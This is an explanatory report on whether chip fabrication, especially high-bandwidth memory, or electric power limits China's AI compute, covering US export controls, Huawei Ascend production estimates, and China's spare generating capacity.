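# Whether chip fabrication or electric power limits China's AI scaling

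## What does an AI chip need, and what has the United States denied China?

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models. A country adds to it by making or buying AI chips, mounting them in servers, and putting the servers in data centres with enough electricity to run them. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks access to the best AI chips and to many of the machines it would need to make comparable ones, largely because of export restrictions that the US government has tightened since 2022. Analysts disagree about whether chips or electricity determines how fast Chinese AI advances. If chips are the shortage, the restrictions are slowing China down and its spare power is of little use, but if power matters more in the long run, the restrictions mostly delay China temporarily.

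Chips, power and buildings are useful only together, so the scarcest of them limits the total. Economists call that input the binding constraint, meaning the one whose increase alone would raise output. Suppose a country has processor silicon for 10 AI chips, memory for 3 and power for 100. It can run 3 chips. Doubling the silicon would not change that, and neither would having power for 100,000 chips, but memory for one more chip would let it run 4. Memory remains the constraint until there is enough for 10 chips, and then silicon becomes the constraint. The way to find the binding constraint is therefore to increase one input at a time and see whether the total rises.

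A chip designer short of the best memory can sometimes use a slower kind. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, appears to have done so with its Ascend 950PR, which has half the memory bandwidth of the older Ascend 910C, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Stockpiles can also hide a shortage for a year or two. The answer may therefore depend on the year and on how good a chip must be to count.

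### From silicon to data centre

An AI chip starts as two products. The first is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. Its computing power depends heavily on the process node, or generation of chipmaking technology. Nodes are named in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser transistors. A single die can cover only about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power per chip put several dies side by side.

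The other product is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A logic die is idle while it waits for data, and ordinary memory, which sits elsewhere on the circuit board, delivers data too slowly. HBM makers stack dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and connect the layers with vertical wires called through-silicon vias. The stack sits beside the logic die, so thousands of short connections can carry data between them in parallel. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary in favour of tighter controls, puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip.

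Advanced packaging joins logic dies and memory stacks on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon that carries dense copper wiring but does no computing. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks. A mistake at this stage is expensive because it can ruin a whole set of good parts. Server makers then link the finished chips into racks, which begin to draw power only in the data centre.

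Nvidia and Huawei design their chips but rely on other companies for most of the manufacturing:

| Step | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Logic die | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC (China), after heavy use of TSMC dies through 2025 |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT and XMC (China), plus a dwindling stock of Korean memory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Outside packaging partners |
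| Linked system | 72 chips in one rack | 384 chips across 16 racks |

"Chip fabrication" therefore covers at least two industries with different difficulties. For logic, the main obstacle is lithography, the printing of circuits with ultraviolet light. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes machines for the newer method, extreme ultraviolet (EUV), and China cannot buy them. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints its finest layers in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, predicted that reliance on DUV would hold SMIC at 7 nm, or a flawed 5 nm, for many years.

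Memory makers also need good lithography, and they must etch deep, narrow holes through each die and stack the dies without damaging them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of the world's HBM, according to AI Frontiers. In early 2026, CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what the Korean companies first produced in 2016, and was developing a generation three to four years behind the leaders.

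SMIC makes logic dies and CXMT makes memory, so an extra production line at one does not relieve a shortage at the other. The binding-constraint test therefore has to treat logic dies and memory as separate inputs. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) treated them separately in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and concluded that memory was the tighter constraint.

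### Three rounds of controls

The first big round came on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes restrictions on finished chips and on the means of making them. The bureau is the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce. For factories it set thresholds by product, and exporters now needed a licence to supply a Chinese plant that made any of these:

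- logic chips with non-planar transistors (the modern, three-dimensional kind) at 16 or 14 nm or below
- DRAM with a half-pitch, a measure of how tightly the circuit lines sit, of 18 nm or less
- NAND flash, a storage memory, with 128 or more layers

The bureau would presume denial of licences for Chinese-owned plants and judge multinationals' plants in China case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help with development or production at such plants. These controls restricted production of both logic dies and memory, though in 2022 the DRAM rule concerned ordinary memory and had no special provision for HBM.

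The limit on finished chips used two measures, total processing power and the speed of the links between chips. The bureau also claimed authority over certain chips made abroad with US technology, since most advanced chips are made outside the United States. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need years to build a new chip that stayed under one of the limits.

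According to CSIS, Nvidia needed only a small change to make its A100 chip legal to sell to China. Nvidia builds its chips with electrical fuses that let it switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew some of these fuses on the A100 to slow the chip's links to other chips, left its processing power intact, and called the result the A800. Nvidia also lightly redesigned the H100 to make the H800, on which the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported training its V3 model. Nvidia's sales to China over the following twelve months exceeded $9 billion, although that figure includes chips with little use in AI. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022.

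The fix came in October 2023, in two rules. One changed the chip thresholds so as to block the A800, the H800 and their equivalents. Under the revised system the relevant measures are a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which relates performance to die area, so slowing the links no longer gets a chip through. The same rule extended the licence requirement to more countries to make rerouting harder. The other rule added further chipmaking tools, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The 2023 round thus fell mainly on purchases of finished chips, with some added pressure on factories. (Washington has since allowed some sales of less advanced Nvidia chips, the H20 and later the H200, and in 2026 it restricted rented servers.)

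That still left a Chinese designer free to buy Korean memory and put it beside a Chinese logic die. On 2 December 2024 the bureau ended this option, on paper, by controlling HBM itself. The control applies above a memory bandwidth density, the bandwidth of the stack or package divided by its area, of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. For a stack covering 100 square millimetres, the threshold is 200 gigabytes per second. The bureau chose density over bandwidth so that nobody could escape the control by using more, smaller stacks.

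The rule names no HBM generation, but the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this threshold, so the control covers even HBM2E, an older generation. Secondary accounts differ on this point, and Patel and colleagues describe the control as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E. Epoch AI reports that the Samsung memory in China's stockpile was largely HBM2E, so under that looser reading Samsung could have kept selling the same product after the deadline.

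An exception covers memory stacks with bandwidth below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, but Huawei cannot use it. The exporter must be from the United States or an allied country, the chip's designer must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site. The finished chip must also generally stay under the AI-chip thresholds. If the packaging site is not under US or allied control, the chips must go back to the exporter, who counts the stacks.

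The December package also targeted China's ability to make its own HBM. According to *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the package covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. US companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list and usually cannot get one. The newly controlled machines included etchers that cut through-silicon via holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

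The bureau also changed its definition of advanced DRAM. Under the old 18 nm test, a factory could pack memory more densely, or stack it, without the memory counting as advanced. The new definition covers any DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The density limit brings in stacked memory.

### What got through

The December 2024 rule took effect the day it was announced, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China that month. The rule hardly surprised the buyers, since US officials had signalled it for most of the year. Huawei relied on the stockpile for much of its production through 2025.

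A second loophole was that the control applies only to HBM sold on its own. If an HBM stack shares a package with a processor, and processing is the package's main function, only the thresholds for the processor apply. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple chips so that buyers in China could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis, which helped expose the trade, judged from the companies' falling revenues that it had stopped, but that evidence is indirect and does not rule out other sellers.

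Much of the equipment is Dutch or Japanese, which makes it harder for the United States to deny. The December rule covered foreign-made tools that contain even one chip produced with US technology, as nearly all do, but it largely exempted companies from countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. According to Patel and colleagues, Dutch and Japanese controls often follow the American ones about six months later, and sometimes never do. Chinese factories use the interval to order years' worth of machines. Some DUV models stayed on sale throughout, including ASML's NXT:1980, which can print 7 nm logic if the buyer accepts the cost. AI Frontiers adds that the 2024 rule missed equipment for hybrid bonding, a way of joining memory layers that future HBM will probably need.

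China's HBM supply depends mostly on CXMT, which was not among the 140 entities the United States added to its Entity List in December 2024. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, which earns 45% of its revenue in China. CXMT had expected to be listed and bought years' worth of equipment in advance. One analysis cited by AI Frontiers found that it probably had enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027.

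CXMT is on a different list, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which it joined in January 2025 (Evertiq, *CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, 2026). A February 2026 version of the list, since withdrawn, differed from the June version mainly in its treatment of CXMT and another memory maker, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Pentagon kept both companies on the list in June, and CXMT has sued to be removed. The designation limits dealings with the US military but does not stop anyone from selling CXMT a machine.

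The Commerce Department had considered adding CXMT to the Entity List more than a year before June 2026, according to Malay Mail (2026). But Koren reports that the department paused export-control actions affecting China after the US and Chinese presidents met in October 2025 (*Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*). CXMT was apparently still unlisted on 12 November 2026, when, according to Reuters, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Secretary to deny it American technology (*Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market*, 2026). Shepardson (2026) described growing anger in Congress over the refusal to list dozens of Chinese companies (*Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*).

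Adding CXMT to the Entity List would have a limited effect, because the factory rules already require American toolmakers to get a licence to supply its advanced DRAM lines. A listing would extend the licence requirement to CXMT's other lines and to a wider range of goods. It would restrict sales by Tokyo Electron and ASML much less as long as the exemption for allied companies stands, and CXMT already has the machines it bought in 2024.

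## How many AI chips can China make, and which part runs short first?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese chip designers produce, so forecasts of Chinese output depend mostly on Huawei's Ascend chips. Ascend production probably rose in 2026, although Patel and colleagues had predicted in September 2025 that it would fall because Huawei would run out of memory. Memory did run short, but Huawei avoided part of the shortage by designing a chip that seems to need no high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

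### Logic for five million chips, memory for 250,000

Chipmakers measure a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of silicon wafers it begins to process each month. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could start 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. SMIC also makes phone processors and other chips on those lines, but Patel and colleagues thought Huawei's Ascend AI chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month.

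The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, contains two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 80 of these dies, so 20,000 wafers a month would yield about 19 million a year before defects. If half of them worked, Huawei would have enough for 4.8 million chips. Patel and colleagues similarly calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for all its dies.

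The least certain number here is the yield, the share of manufactured parts that work. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited reports of yields below 50% at SMIC, against 90% at TSMC. But the yield would have to be extremely low to change the conclusion, because at 20,000 wafers a month, 3 working dies in every 100 would be enough for more than 250,000 chips.

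While SMIC expanded, Huawei could also use 2.9 million dies it had obtained from TSMC in violation of export controls. These were enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, and Patel and colleagues expected them to last until about the middle of 2026.

Memory was much scarcer. A 910C needs eight HBM stacks. China had collected 13 million foreign stacks, mostly from Samsung and mostly before the controls took effect, enough for about 1.6 million chips. After that, Huawei would depend on CXMT, which Patel and colleagues expected to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips, or 300,000 at the top of their range. They therefore forecast that Ascend output would drop from 805,000 in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026 if no more foreign memory got in.

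The Chinese government seems to have made a similar diagnosis. In trade talks, according to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM and did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. (Negotiators may of course ask for what they think they can get, rather than for what they need most.)

CXMT was the problem even though it is one of the world's largest makers of ordinary memory. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT could start about 265,000 wafers a month but used only 5,000 of them for HBM. They expect it to use 30,000 a month for HBM by the end of 2026.

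China's HBM shortage is partly technical. Wang and colleagues model a 35% yield for the memory dies and a 70% yield for stacking them, which leaves about a quarter of the potential output. Memory makers also have a financial reason to make ordinary DRAM instead. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide memory shortage has made those bits very profitable. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026, and its listing prospectus does not mention HBM. The HBM shortage is therefore to some extent a business decision, which Beijing could overrule. Wang and colleagues already assume some government pressure when they forecast 100,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028.

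### How Huawei made more chips anyway

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, five times the forecast for a year without foreign memory. It builds the total from the memory available for each model:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with slower memory that is not HBM
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with foreign HBM, from the old stockpile and from smuggling in 2025
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller maker XMC
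- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM

The stockpile lasted longer than Patel and colleagues had expected. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million foreign memory stacks, or 10.4 million. The chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, including the stacks lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

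The forecast for Chinese HBM was less accurate than the chip counts suggest. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted enough for 250,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimates 240,000. But the forecast was for 910Cs, which have eight stacks each, and the estimate is for 950DTs, which have four. The 240,000 chips therefore contain just under a million stacks, while Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make 2 million. Part of the difference is explained by other designers taking some of CXMT's output and by losses in packaging. Epoch AI also took its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis, so its estimate is not an independent check. Chinese HBM appears to have stayed about as scarce as SemiAnalysis predicted, but nobody outside the companies has counted the chips.

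The 950PR was the bigger surprise because Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei then designed half of its planned 2026 output around it. Huawei calls the memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as its own form of HBM, but has not said where or how it is made, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Epoch AI infers from the chip's bandwidth and a purported photograph that the memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in volume.

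How well such a chip performs depends on which stage of a language model's work it handles. The model first processes the user's whole prompt (prefill), then generates its answer one token, a word or part of a word, at a time (decode). During prefill, the chip can read the model's weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens together, so its arithmetic speed matters most. During decode, it has to read the weights again for each new token, along with stored results from the text so far, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

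Suppose a model fills 128 gigabytes of memory and the chip must read all of it for each token. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes per second, so each token takes 80 milliseconds and a user gets at most 12 or 13 tokens a second. The 950DT uses the same logic dies but reads 4 terabytes per second, which raises the limit to about 31. Serving many users with each read increases total output but doesn't speed up anyone's answer. Slow token generation also hurts training, because in reinforcement learning a model generates huge numbers of attempts and learns from the results.

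The 950PR is therefore a good prefill chip that works best alongside chips with HBM. Huawei can raise its chip count by making more 950PRs, but it will eventually need more HBM to use them well. Epoch AI sees no sign of another such chip in Huawei's plans through 2029.

The figure of 750,000, which comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, may also be too high. In October 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that only modest numbers of the 950PR had reached the market. He said Huawei was still testing large 950DT systems and would begin volume deliveries around the end of the year, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (roughly, "Huawei's AI chips: not enough to sell"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. If all the 950DTs were delayed until 2027, Epoch AI's total for 2026 would fall to about 1.2 million.

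### Why the estimates disagree

Published figures for China's AI chip production in 2025 range from 200,000 to more than 800,000. Because of this uncertainty, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), uses a middle case and a high case twice as large.

| Source | Date | Chips | Share of Nvidia's compute | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | June 2025 | 200,000 in 2025, all Chinese AI chips | Not given | Official statement |
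| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 in 2025; up to 300,000 in 2026 without foreign HBM | Not given | Tallies of dies and memory stacks, foreign ones included |
| McGuire, middle case | December 2025 | 400,000 in 2025; 1 million in 2026; 2 million in 2027 | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 | Top of the published range, then assumed growth |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 in 2025; 2 million in 2026; 4 million in 2027 | About 5%, then 4%, then 2% | Double the middle case |
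| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 in 2025; 1.5 million in 2026 | Under 4% in 2026 | Memory supply, source by source |

Some of the disagreement is probably about what to count. Patel and colleagues count every finished Ascend, including those with Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. The Commerce Department referred to chips that China would make, and a count of chips with Chinese logic dies would be much lower. Patel and colleagues nevertheless considered 200,000 far too low. Huawei's disclosures tend to support them. In September 2026 the company said it had deployed more than 1,000 large 910C systems, according to 虎嗅网. If each has 384 chips, the total is at least 384,000 chips, though some will date from 2026.

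Some of the spread in estimates comes from mixing up years. McGuire says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but SemiAnalysis's own figure for that year is 805,000. The lower range looks like its forecast for 2026.

Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will reach 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026, rather than average that rate over the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Because the industry is growing so fast, these two assumptions cut its estimate for Chinese HBM in 2026 by a factor of four. Without them, the same data would give an estimate of nearly a million 950DTs.

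McGuire presented 800,000 chips in 2025 as an aggressive assumption, but Epoch AI now treats it as the most likely figure, as do Patel and colleagues. His high case is therefore the more realistic one for that year, and Epoch AI's figure for 2026 falls midway between his two cases. This makes little difference to the comparison with Nvidia. Epoch AI converts output into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated processing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. Even at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, its total is only 6% of Nvidia's.

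### Prices and shortages in late 2026

Prices rose, as one would expect in a shortage. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card in September 2026, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Its competitor Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. The price of Huawei's 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000, and the chip had sold out by late August (Liang 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*).

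Reuters' sources blamed the price rises on HBM, which Chinese companies were buying on the grey market at several times the price outside China. HBM probably does explain the rise for the 950DT. But the price of the 950PR also rose by about a third, from 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, although its memory is probably closer to LPDDR than to standard HBM. Ordinary DRAM has become much more expensive everywhere, and buyers who cannot get one Ascend model may bid for another. The price rises therefore do not prove that HBM is the only bottleneck.

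Comments by Huawei's executives give some reason to think that logic is tight too. Xu said that Ascend supply fell far short of domestic demand and urged suppliers to work faster. Asked how Huawei divides advanced chips between phones and AI, another executive, Richard Yu, said that China's advanced chipmaking capacity could not keep up with demand, according to 虎嗅网. The phone business was getting what it needed for its current shipments. If phones get priority on SMIC's lines, Huawei could run short of Ascend dies even though SMIC has enough capacity in total. But Yu gave no numbers, and the estimates of SMIC's capacity leave a lot of slack.

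It is also unclear how much of Huawei's HBM comes from Chinese manufacturers. Huawei has branded the 950DT's memory HiZQ 2.0 without saying who makes it. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report in The Information that Huawei told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The report relies on anonymous sources, and both Korean companies say they comply with the rules. If it is true, Chinese HBM was still scarce enough in late 2026 for Huawei to plan its best chip around memory it cannot legally buy. Huawei has also moved that chip forward by three quarters, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, so it will need the memory sooner.

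### From memory to process node

Chinese HBM production should grow quickly after 2026, and Huawei's weaker logic will then account for more of its disadvantage against Nvidia. Epoch AI compares Nvidia with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM, and splits Nvidia's lead into two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times as much total compute. In 2028 the memory factor falls to 11 but the compute-per-gigabyte factor rises to 9, so Nvidia still has about 100 times as much.

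The compute factor depends largely on the process node. SMIC needs several passes for its finest layers because its DUV machines cannot print lines close enough together in one exposure. In this technique, called multipatterning, each pass uses its own mask and has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres, so the factory makes fewer wafers and ruins more dies. SMIC's best node in mass production packs 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC node Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to stay ahead by about a factor of two through 2030.

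A designer can make up for low transistor density with a bigger die, but defects make this expensive. If defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of 12%. The formula gives about 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for 400 mm² dies, roughly the size Huawei chose for the 950. With the smaller dies, Huawei gets about twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

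The tradeoff is that the 950 has less processing power on paper than the 910C it follows. McGuire takes this as a sign that SMIC is struggling and that TSMC may have made most or even all of the earlier dies. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970, due in 2028. SMIC's next node will be only about 20% denser, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies in each package. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, but the first Ascend built this way is due in 2030, and a stack works only if both of its dies work.

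Epoch AI's model assumes that HBM, rather than logic, still limits the number of chips in 2028, so another stack of memory would add to output, though much less than the same stack adds for Nvidia. Huawei could put more logic beside each gigabyte, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC, and logic could become the scarce input.

The factor of 9 is also uncertain because it assumes that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip will have 256 gigabytes of memory. Early reports said a terabyte, and newer ones mention as little as 192 gigabytes. Nvidia is limiting the memory in each chip because HBM is scarce for everyone. The growing gap in compute per gigabyte therefore comes partly from Nvidia's response to the memory shortage and only partly from better transistors.

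### Could the shortage end sooner?

The brokerage Bernstein has forecast a surplus of Chinese inference chips, which run finished models, by 2028. This is more plausible than comparisons with Nvidia suggest, because a surplus depends on what Chinese customers want to buy. Huawei could fall far behind Nvidia and still have unsold stock. Inference is also where Huawei does best. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese HBM, measured by the memory bandwidth that matters most for decode, to grow about ninefold between 2026 and 2028, to 3.2% of Nvidia's.

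But demand is growing too. McGuire argues that China's need for compute is rising exponentially, faster than its chip output. The sold-out products of 2026 fit his view better than Bernstein's. A surplus of prefill chips would also not help much with decode.

The best argument that the shortage could end earlier is the size of CXMT's ordinary memory business. Patel and colleagues thought China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers, once CXMT had the tools to convert its lines. At eight stacks per chip, 20 million stacks would be enough for 2.5 million 910Cs. They called their own forecast somewhat conservative.

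Epoch AI tried an even more generous scenario for 2030, in which Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. This is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026.

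## Does China have enough electricity for its AI chips?

China has far more electricity than its AI chips can use. A year's output of Huawei's Ascend chips would use about 0.2% of the country's electricity consumption. Even if China made as much AI compute as Nvidia does, a year's output would need only about 6% of that consumption, including cooling. Finding data center sites and connecting them to the grid would get harder only if China had many more chips.

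### How much power is spare?

China's installed capacity, the most power its generators could produce at once, was 3,890 gigawatts at the end of 2025 (Xinhua, *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity*, 2026). China added 543 gigawatts of this in 2025 (Mercom India, *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity*, 2026). The official total was 4,010 gigawatts by the end of May 2026 (Xinhua, *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts*, 2026). The country consumed 10,368 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (S&P Global, *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time*, 2026).

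China's 3.89 terawatts of power plants ran for the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full power in 2025, or 36% of the year. At full power all year, they would have produced about 34,000 terawatt-hours, more than three times what China consumed. Most of the new capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night. Wind and solar made up 47% of installed capacity at the end of 2025 but 22% of the year's output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026).

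Grid operators need enough power for the hour of highest demand. The record for summer 2026 was 1.557 terawatts, according to Mysteel's *NDRC* (2026). That is well under half of China's 4 terawatts of capacity, but much of the wind and solar capacity produces little on a hot, still evening, so not all of the rest is spare.

Goldman Sachs forecasts that China will have about 400 gigawatts of "effective" spare capacity by 2030, over three times the 120 gigawatts it expects all the world's data centres to need (Cingari, 2025, *America Could Lose AI Race Against China Due To Power Crunch*). The figure appears to be a reserve margin, the gap between peak demand and the generation available to meet it from coal, gas, nuclear and renewable plants. Goldman puts it at 25% of China's summer peak in 2030, compared with 19% in the United States in 2025.

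Data centres could not use all 400 gigawatts, because grids typically try to keep a reserve of at least 15% of peak demand, according to Insurance Journal (2026). On Goldman's figures, that reserve would be at least 240 gigawatts, leaving at most 160 gigawatts for new uses. Goldman's forecast may also be too generous, because if 400 gigawatts is 25% of peak demand, it assumes a 2030 peak of 1.6 terawatts, which China almost reached in 2026.

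The government's plan for the power system, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划* (roughly, "15th Five-Year Plan for building a new power system"), gives a less optimistic picture. It puts the supply adequacy ratio below 1.1 for 2025 and sets a binding target above 1.1 for 2030. The plan does not define the ratio. If it compares dependable supply with peak demand, the margin in 2025 was under 10%, or about 150 gigawatts. Still, according to Sxcoal's *China's power supply stable as summer peak enters critical phase, NEA*, the grid had met three record peaks by mid-July 2026 with no requests for customers to cut their use.

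### What the chips would draw

Huawei sells a system called the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips. The whole system, including networking and storage, draws about 559 kilowatts, according to Shilov in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. That is 1.46 kilowatts per chip. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), estimates that the system draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Using Shilov's figure of 145 kilowatts for the Nvidia rack, that is 1.55 kilowatts per Ascend.

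Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026. If each drew 1.5 kilowatts, like the 910C, they would draw about 2.3 gigawatts in total. Running all year at full power, they would use 20 terawatt-hours, or 0.2% of national consumption. China's consumption grew by about 490 terawatt-hours in 2025, so this is about two weeks' growth. Most of the 2026 chips are newer models that may draw more or less than the 910C, but even double the power would be only about 0.4% of national consumption.

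If China could make as many chips as it liked, it would need about 39 million Ascends to match Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents, because an average 2026 Ascend has 0.59 times the processing power of an Nvidia H100. Those chips would draw 59 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads would add about a fifth if the data centres met the limit for China's national computing hubs described in Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (2026), bringing the total to about 71 gigawatts, or 620 terawatt-hours a year.

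That would fit into the 160 gigawatts left over in Goldman's forecast. A second year of making as many chips would use nearly all the rest, and after that China would need to build power plants specifically for AI. Power could therefore become what limits China's AI scaling, but only after Huawei had raised its output about 26-fold and kept it there for two years.

China would run short of data-centre space before electricity. Rystad Energy expects the country's data-centre capacity to grow by 8 gigawatts in 2026, and its forecasts imply that about two-thirds of the capacity added from then to 2030 will be for AI and other high-performance computing. At that share, a year's new capacity could power and cool about 3 million of Huawei's Ascend chips, twice the company's annual output. Imported chips and chips from other Chinese designers also use some of this capacity.

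But builders could speed up. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), another SemiAnalysis study, reports that China routinely finishes 100-megawatt data centres in under 12 months. Huawei's 2026 AI chip output would fill about 27 of them.

Grid connections are slower. In Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026), Wang Zesen, of a State Grid research institute in northern Hebei, says that connecting a data centre to a substation of 220 kilovolts or more takes at least three to five years. This is hard to reconcile with completing 100-megawatt buildings in a year, unless developers use smaller connections or secure the large ones well in advance. Grid operators would have time to prepare for a gradual rise in chip output, but a sudden rise, for example if Washington dropped its export controls, could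 leave chips idle for several years for lack of power.

### Trading power for chip efficiency

The CloudMatrix 384 shows how Huawei uses China's abundant power. One Ascend 910C has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so Huawei links more than five times as many chips as Nvidia does in its rack. The chips fill 12 racks, and network switches fill another 4. Huawei needs optical links over those distances, with 6,912 transceivers to convert electrical signals to light and back. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie, the system has almost double the computing power of Nvidia's rack and 3.6 times the memory capacity, but it uses 2.5 times as much power per unit of computation.

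Some people argue that electricity will decide the AI race, because Chinese companies can run large numbers of inefficient chips while American companies may have better chips but not enough electricity to run them. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap", and Elon Musk has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because it is adding generating capacity so quickly. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports both views, along with an International Energy Agency estimate that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies.

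There is good evidence that the United States is short of electricity for AI. Morgan Stanley expects US data centres to be 44 gigawatts short of power between 2025 and 2028, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. *Powering China's data centres* (Flowers and Thompson, 2025) reports that buyers in the United States wait an average of 143 weeks for a transformer, while Chinese transformers are available in 48. In *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Li (2026) compares the race to a wooden barrel, which holds only as much as its shortest stave allows, and argues that electricity is the short stave for the United States.

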